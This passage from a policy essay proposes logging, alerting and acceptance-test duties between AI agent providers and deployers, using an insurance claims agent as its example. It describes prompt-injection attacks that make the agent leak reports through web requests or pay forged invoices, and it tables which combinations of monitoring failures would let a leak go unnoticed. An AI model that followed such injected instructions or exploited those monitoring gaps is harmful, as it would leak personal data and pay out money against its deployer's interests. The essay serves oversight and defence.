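Under the proposal, the web request would reach the insurer's archive within 15 minutes. Suppose the insurer has a rule that the claims agent should open only news, weather and power-company websites. The insurer's software would flag the unfamiliar address, and an employee could open the session that day and find the reports in the outgoing request. The insurer would then send the invoice to the provider, which could search other customers' sessions for the same hidden instructions and warn any other victims.

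If the insurer's check failed, the provider's alert would be a second chance to catch the leak. Suppose the provider's software raised the alert at 10:00 on Thursday 5 November. It would reach the insurer by 10:00 on Friday, even if the provider's staff had not read it. If the insurer took another day to confirm the leak, its 72-hour deadline under the GDPR would fall at 10:00 on Tuesday 10 November, nine days earlier than in the original example. The claimants would also learn of the leak about nine days sooner.

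| What goes wrong | What still catches the leak |
|---|---|
| The insurer does not check web addresses | The provider's alert, by 6 November |
| The export leaves out web requests | The provider's alert, by 6 November |
| The provider misses the pattern or does not send the alert | The insurer's check of the export, on 2 November |
| The export leaves out web requests and the provider sends no alert | Possibly nothing, until the stolen reports turn up |

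The last row shows a serious weakness, because both failures are the provider's. Testing the export every month is the insurer's best protection. The insurer could also prevent this leak by limiting the browser to approved websites, which would work even if nobody was monitoring the agent.

### A series of wrong payments

Suppose an attacker sends one forged invoice a day for 20 days, and the agent pays €450 each time into the same bank account. A daily limit of €2,000 would not help, since the wrong payments add only €450 a day. A better rule would flag any account that receives money for a second, apparently unrelated claim. The insurer's software would then stop the agent after two payments, limiting the loss to €900 instead of €9,000.

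The provider has no equivalent check, because each session looks like an ordinary claim. If the insurer has no such rule, the fraud will probably continue until a real policyholder complains. When that happens on day 45, all 20 session records will still exist. The insurer could trace the payments to the invoices, but it would already have lost the money.

An attacker who used a different account each time would also avoid the rule. The insurer could therefore have a person check a random tenth of small payments against the original documents. This would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of selecting at least one of the 20, but the reviewer would still have to recognise the forgery.

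If the provider failed to keep the session record, the insurer could still detect the payments from its own log, but it would struggle to establish why the agent accepted the invoices. The provider might also lose the evidence that its harness had worked properly. Under the contract, a missing record should count against the company that had to keep it, unless that company can show that the fault lay elsewhere.

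Duplicate payments caused by a faulty harness require a different check. In *HGC*, Majid (2026) proposes that organisations keep control of approvals and execution records in their own software, so that they can change agent providers without losing either. Each proposed action gets a key made up of the run, the action and its revision. The organisation's software sends the action at most once. If the reply is lost, the software records the outcome as unknown and holds back conflicting actions until someone finds out what happened.

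If the insurer's payment code worked this way, it would reject the 20 repeated requests in the earlier harness example, provided they carried the same keys. If the harness gave them new keys, the code would also have to compare claim numbers. Majid's approach ties each approval to an exact amount and recipient, so the agent couldn't obtain approval for a €600 payment and then change the account number. The design has not been implemented or measured, but a payment system can adopt these checks without the rest of it.

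### Acceptance tests

A deployer should test whether these duties are being met before it gives an agent access to real money or personal data. In the first test, the insurer has the agent carry out harmless actions whose results the insurer can verify independently. The agent pays €1 into the insurer's own account, uses the browser to open a page on the insurer's website, and runs a sandboxed program that contacts the same site. Each action must appear in the export within 15 minutes, with the correct amount or address. The test includes the program because its web request might appear in the gateway's list but not in the tool call.

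The insurer should run 60 tests of each kind before launch. If the export randomly drops one entry in 20, the chance that 60 tests expose the fault is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. After launch, ten tests a month would give the same chance over six months. The insurer should also delete an entry from a copy of the export and check whether its own software detects the deletion. Zhao suggests a similar experiment with deleted records and re-signed logs, but has not yet run it.

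The second test is a notice drill. The provider sends a practice warning to the insurer's security contact at an unannounced time. A named person has to acknowledge it within four hours and find the session mentioned in it. The four-hour limit is a judgement, meant to leave most of the first day for stopping the agent. The companies should repeat the drill every quarter, the interval CoSAI uses for testing human override on moderately autonomous agents. They should also run it with the insurer sending the warning to the provider.

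The insurer should also test how outsiders report problems. An employee could use a private email address to report one of the agent's test visits, giving only the website, the time and the network address. The provider should identify the session and reply within 72 hours. OpenAI's warning to the Australian agency sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours, a problem that a drill would probably have revealed.

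For the third test, the insurer picks a random session between 45 and 180 days old and gives the exported record to an investigator who did not work on the claim. The investigator has one working day to explain from the record what the agent read, which instructions applied, what it did and who approved it. The time limit is a judgement. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an agent incident as the whole sequence of steps that led to it, and the investigator should describe the session in the same way. The investigator then compares this account with the bank statement and the mailbox.

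Zhao's three possible verdicts are useful for scoring this test. Suppose the claim is that a person approved every payment above €500 in October. If the approval log is complete, a single such payment without an approval contradicts the claim. To support the claim, the insurer needs evidence that it has examined every payment, and it must find a matching approval for each one above €500. If part of the approval log is missing, the claim may be undecidable, and the investigator names the missing record. An undecidable result should count as a failed test, even though it doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule.

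### Objections and changes

**Storage cost.** For an agent that works mainly with text, 180 days of free storage would take up a modest amount of space. If an average session record is one megabyte, a provider with a million sessions a month would accumulate about six terabytes in six months, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Providers may still object to the cost, and backups, indexing and security would add to it, but probably not enough to justify leaving customers without evidence.

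The objection is stronger for screenshots, copies of the sandbox and full network traffic, which can be thousands of times larger. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes efficient collection and storage as an open research problem. The proposal should therefore let providers delete these files after 72 hours unless an alert or a customer's request puts them on hold. That matches the period for which US federal agencies must keep full network traffic.

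The retention period should also depend on what the agent can do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends a standard initial period, with longer storage for riskier uses such as financial decisions and online purchases. An agent that can only read public web pages could have a 30-day default. The full 180 days should apply to agents that can spend money, change records or read personal data.

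A hospital might not want its provider to hold patients' records for six months, for privacy reasons. Providers already keep some of this material. OpenAI says its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, and it keeps them for up to 30 days by default. If it kept them for 180 days, a breach could expose six times as much data.

The rule should therefore change so that the deployer can have the provider delete the text once the deployer has confirmed that an export arrived intact. The provider would keep a smaller record for 180 days, containing the time, the tool, the result, the domain name of each website and a hash of the deleted text. The hash would later show whether the deployer had altered its copy. The provider could still keep the text of sessions it had flagged for suspected misuse, under its existing policies.

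If the provider deleted text early, it could no longer search that text for a newly discovered prompt injection, and the evidence would disappear if the deployer lost its copy. Ezell and colleagues accept that full investigations may be impossible under zero data retention, and suggest limiting who can have it. A hospital with good archives could reasonably choose early deletion, but a firm that has never tested its exports should not.

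**Exposure of model reasoning.** Providers have good reasons not to share everything a model writes while reasoning. Competitors could train their own models on the text, and attackers could use it to improve a prompt injection, as Radware's researchers did while developing ShadowLeak. In Anthropic's event stream, the thinking entry shows progress but omits the content.

Deployers usually need the agent's reasoning less than the rest of the record. In the leak, the invoice and the outgoing request would establish what happened. Ezell and colleagues also warn that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. The proposal should therefore require the provider to give the deployer the agent's inputs and actions, but not its raw reasoning. The provider should keep the reasoning for as long as it keeps the session's text and, after a serious incident, show it to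 an independent investigator under a confidentiality agreement. The investigator's access would help when the companies disagree about whether the model or the insurer's instructions caused a mistake.

**Small deployers.** A furniture shop that uses an agent for refunds can't employ a security team. If the proposal required the shop to monitor the agent itself, the shop could not comply, and the provider would have an excuse after every incident. Small deployers should therefore be able to delegate monitoring to a specialist firm, the application's vendor or the provider.

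The shop would remain accountable for setting its limits, such as the largest refund and the most the agent can pay out in a day. The company it hired would be accountable for running the checks. Providers should supply sensible default limits, so a shop that changes nothing still has some protection. Providers could charge for the monitoring, but not for the underlying records.

A provider that monitors its own agent might be slow to report a fault in its harness. It should therefore tell the shop each month how many refunds the agent made and their total value, so the owner can compare these figures with the bank statement. An independent laboratory could run the larger set of acceptance tests once for many customers, and each shop would then only need to try a €1 refund itself.

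Most alerts will be false, and large deployers will receive many of them. In the earlier example, a deployer with a tenth of the provider's sessions would receive about 100 alerts a month and spend 50 hours reviewing them, at half an hour each.

The provider should therefore send an alert straight to a person only when there is evidence that data has leaked or that the agent has entered an outsider's system. All other alerts should go to the deployer's software, which checks them against the business rules and passes on only those that still look suspicious. Out of 100 false alerts, two would remain if that check wrongly kept 2%, and 20 would remain if it kept 20%, which would take about ten hours of work. The companies should review these figures every quarter and make the detector less sensitive if nearly every alert is false. They should agree on that change and record it, because a less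 sensitive detector will miss some harm.

### Contract, standard or statute

A contract is the quickest way to introduce these duties. The insurer could attach the matrix to its order form, pay only if the acceptance tests are passed, and state what happens if a record is missing. Zhao advises buyers to ask who writes each record and whether they or their auditor can obtain it. Financial firms have some leverage because DORA already requires audit rights in contracts for important services, but a furniture shop that accepts standard terms online has almost none. A contract also may not give outsiders any enforceable rights.

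An industry standard could spare each customer from negotiating its own version. CoSAI tells buyers to ask platform providers for time commitments on incidents, and its framework already has the right format, so a future version could add columns for the recipient and delivery time. Kainan and Hershman quote a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit software-security organisation, that calls for logs of security-critical actions to include the approver, the time, the action's details and the outcome. Those requirements could go straight into a contract, but they don't specify who must send the log to whom.

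Official standards for AI logging are also nearly complete. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the draft European standard was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. In late September, Zhao listed it as awaiting approval and an international counterpart as a final draft. Standards bodies can revise technical details such as export formats more easily than legislatures can. However, companies help write many of these standards and can usually choose whether to follow them, so a provider that dislikes free delivery could oppose it or ignore it.

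A statute could bind every provider and protect people who have no contract, but the EU's AI Act shows the danger of a vague one. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* points out that Article 21 lets authorities see a high-risk system's automatic logs when the provider controls them, but the provider decides how detailed those logs are. The logs could therefore lack the information authorities need. The Act's rules also leave out most ordinary business agents, and legislation takes years to change.

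The best approach is probably to use contracts, standards and legislation for different duties. Customers with bargaining power can put delivery, warnings and tests into contracts now, and standards bodies can turn the clauses that work into a common format. Legislators should concentrate on a free basic record for small deployers and a duty to warn outsiders, which the market is least likely to provide. Reid and colleagues map similar gaps, which neither individual organisations nor voluntary groups can close. The garage, for example, has no contract to negotiate and no seat on the committee that writes the standard.
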